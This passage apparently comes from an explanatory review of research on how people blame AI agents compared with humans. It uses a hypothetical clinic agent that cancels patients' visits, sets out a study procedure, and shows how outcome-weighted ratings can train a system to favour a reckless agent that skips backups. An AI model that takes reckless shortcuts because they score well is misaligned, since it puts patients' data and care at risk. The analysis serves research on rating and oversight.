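> A software fault made the agent register 40 follow-up visits as duplicates, and it cancelled them. It had no information that any patient would miss an appointment. One patient missed an urgent change of medication and spent a week in hospital.

Earlier findings make different predictions about how readers would react.

| Earlier finding | Prediction for the two reports |
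|---|---|
| People blamed a robot farm manager more when it knew about the pollution | More blame for the agent in the intent report |
| Learning that a crash was deliberate raised blame for a self-driving car about half as much as for a taxi driver | More blame in the intent report, but a smaller increase than for a human receptionist |
| In the equations for Alice, people judge accidents more harshly for machines, and very harmful deliberate acts slightly more harshly for humans | The malfunction seems worse than a receptionist's honest mistake, while the intentional act seems slightly less bad than a receptionist's |
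| People say that a misplaced wire is to blame for a short circuit | Little difference, or more blame for the malfunction |

The first three predictions are compatible. Readers could blame the agent more for intent than for malfunction, yet judge it more harshly than they would a human only when the report describes a malfunction. The fourth would hold if people blame machines merely for failing to work properly. Nobody has run this comparison, so all four predictions are inferences.

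Neither report states who wanted a shorter waiting list. The study of the AI that hacked a bank suggests that readers would blame a manager who ordered the cancellations far more than the agent. They would probably blame the agent more if it had chosen the cancellations as a means to a harmless goal. Omitting this information could therefore affect blame as much as the choice between "intent" and "malfunction".

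The two reports also describe different facts, so readers who react differently to them aren't necessarily being unfair. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would keep the facts the same and change only the verbs, such as from "the agent decided to cancel" to "the scheduling process cancelled". In a real report, the writer should separately state the goal people gave the system, the information it had, the actions they had authorized and any fault investigators found, and leave open whatever investigators don't yet know. This advice is an inference from the crash study, in which the gap between judgements of a self-driving car and a taxi driver closed as participants learned more facts.

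A report should also name the model and version. Manoli and colleagues argue that designers should allow for the risk that one system's mistake worsens people's view of all AIs. Naming the model may help readers work out which other products have the same fault, though nobody has tested whether it reduces the harm to unrelated systems' reputations.

### A procedure for testing reactions

Before releasing a system, a developer can use these experiments' methods to study how people will judge its behaviour. The table sets out the steps for the clinic incident. "Tested" means that an experiment has shown the step can change or separate people's answers, not that the step predicts public reaction after a real accident.

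| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Match a human version | Have a receptionist cancel the same visits with the same information, authority and result | Tested: added facts and small changes of wording have closed gaps between human and machine |
| Name the designers in one AI version | State in that version alone that the clinic's engineers programmed the agent | Tested by Chen and Xie in the mine train story |
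| Separate the questions | Ask what the agent should do, then reveal what it did and ask about wrongness and blame | Tested by Malle and colleagues, who found similar norms but different blame |
| Vary the agent's state of mind and the outcome independently | Combine deliberate and mistaken cancellations with a patient who is harmed and one who is not | Tested in part by Stuart and Kneer, who varied knowledge and harm |
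| Rate each party on its own scale | Ask about the agent, the clinic, the developer and the patient without a fixed total | Inferred from differences between studies |
| Keep a record of refusals | Identify people who think that nobody can blame a machine, and report results with and without them | Inferred from the drone and mine studies |

The procedure combines three agents (a human, an AI, and an AI whose designers the story names) with two states of mind and two outcomes, so it needs 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the story. Each participant should read only one.

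The order of the questions is a compromise. People who have learned that a patient went to hospital may revise their view of what the agent should have done, so the question about norms has to come first. But answering it may commit them to a position and affect how much blame they give later. A careful developer would omit the norms question for some participants and check whether their blame ratings differ.

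To identify refusals, Malle and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgment, then used a computer program to search the explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and "merely programmed". People checked a sample. Two human readers agreed on 93% of cases. Lima and colleagues found people very divided over whether to blame an AI at all, so a developer should look at the spread of the ratings as well as the average.

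The number of participants depends on the question. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 394 people in each, or 788 in total. A developer may also want to know whether a bad outcome adds more blame for an AI than for a human. That requires comparing two differences, each with its own random error, across four groups:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 ÷ 0.2² = 784

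The total is about 3,100 people, four times as many as for the simple gap. A small company could reasonably test only the larger effects.

### Good decisions with bad luck

Human ratings also shape AI systems directly. Chen and Xie describe training methods that use people's choices and comparisons to infer what a system should aim for. If raters react mainly to outcomes, they can train the system to pursue the wrong aims.

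Imagine two AI agents that update a clinic's patient records. One makes a backup first and still has a 1% chance of losing data. The other skips the backup to save an hour and has a 10% chance of losing data. Suppose that a rater scores the care taken at 9 out of 10 for the careful agent and 2 for the reckless one, and scores the outcome at 9 if all goes well and 1 if data disappear. The overall score is:

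score = (1 − w) × care + w × outcome

Here w, from 0 to 1, is the weight the rater gives to the outcome. The table compares a careful decision that ended badly with a reckless one that ended well.

| Weight on the outcome (w) | Careful, but data lost | Reckless, but all went well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

The reckless agent scores higher than the careful one once the outcome's weight, w, exceeds 7/15, or about 0.47. With a pass mark of 5, a rater who sets w at 0.8 fails the careful agent and passes the reckless one.

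Rating more jobs helps because reckless agents fail more often, but the reckless agent still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten jobs without losing anything. Even a very large number of ratings may not be enough if the raters also reward speed. Suppose a good result earns 1 point, the hour saved adds 0.2 to a good result, and a loss of data earns nothing. The careful agent averages 0.99 points and the reckless one 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so training favours the reckless agent. Training would favour the careful agent only if each loss of data subtracted more than 1 point.

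It is uncertain whether raters make this mistake more with machines than with humans. In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, 459 people judged an officer or a computer that ordered the missile strike, with either a good or a bad result. A good result raised the decision-maker's average acceptability rating from 2.37 to 3.08, and the increase didn't differ significantly between the officer and the computer (p = 0.112). Stuart and Kneer even found that people blamed their robot less when harm occurred. Developers should therefore measure how much weight their own raters give to outcomes.

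Raters could score a decision knowing only what the system knew and did, then score it again after learning the result. The difference between the two scores would show how much the outcome affected their judgement. Developers could train the system on the first score and keep the results of many runs as separate evidence of risks the raters failed to foresee. These suggestions are inferred, and a trial would need to check whether systems trained this way cause fewer losses.
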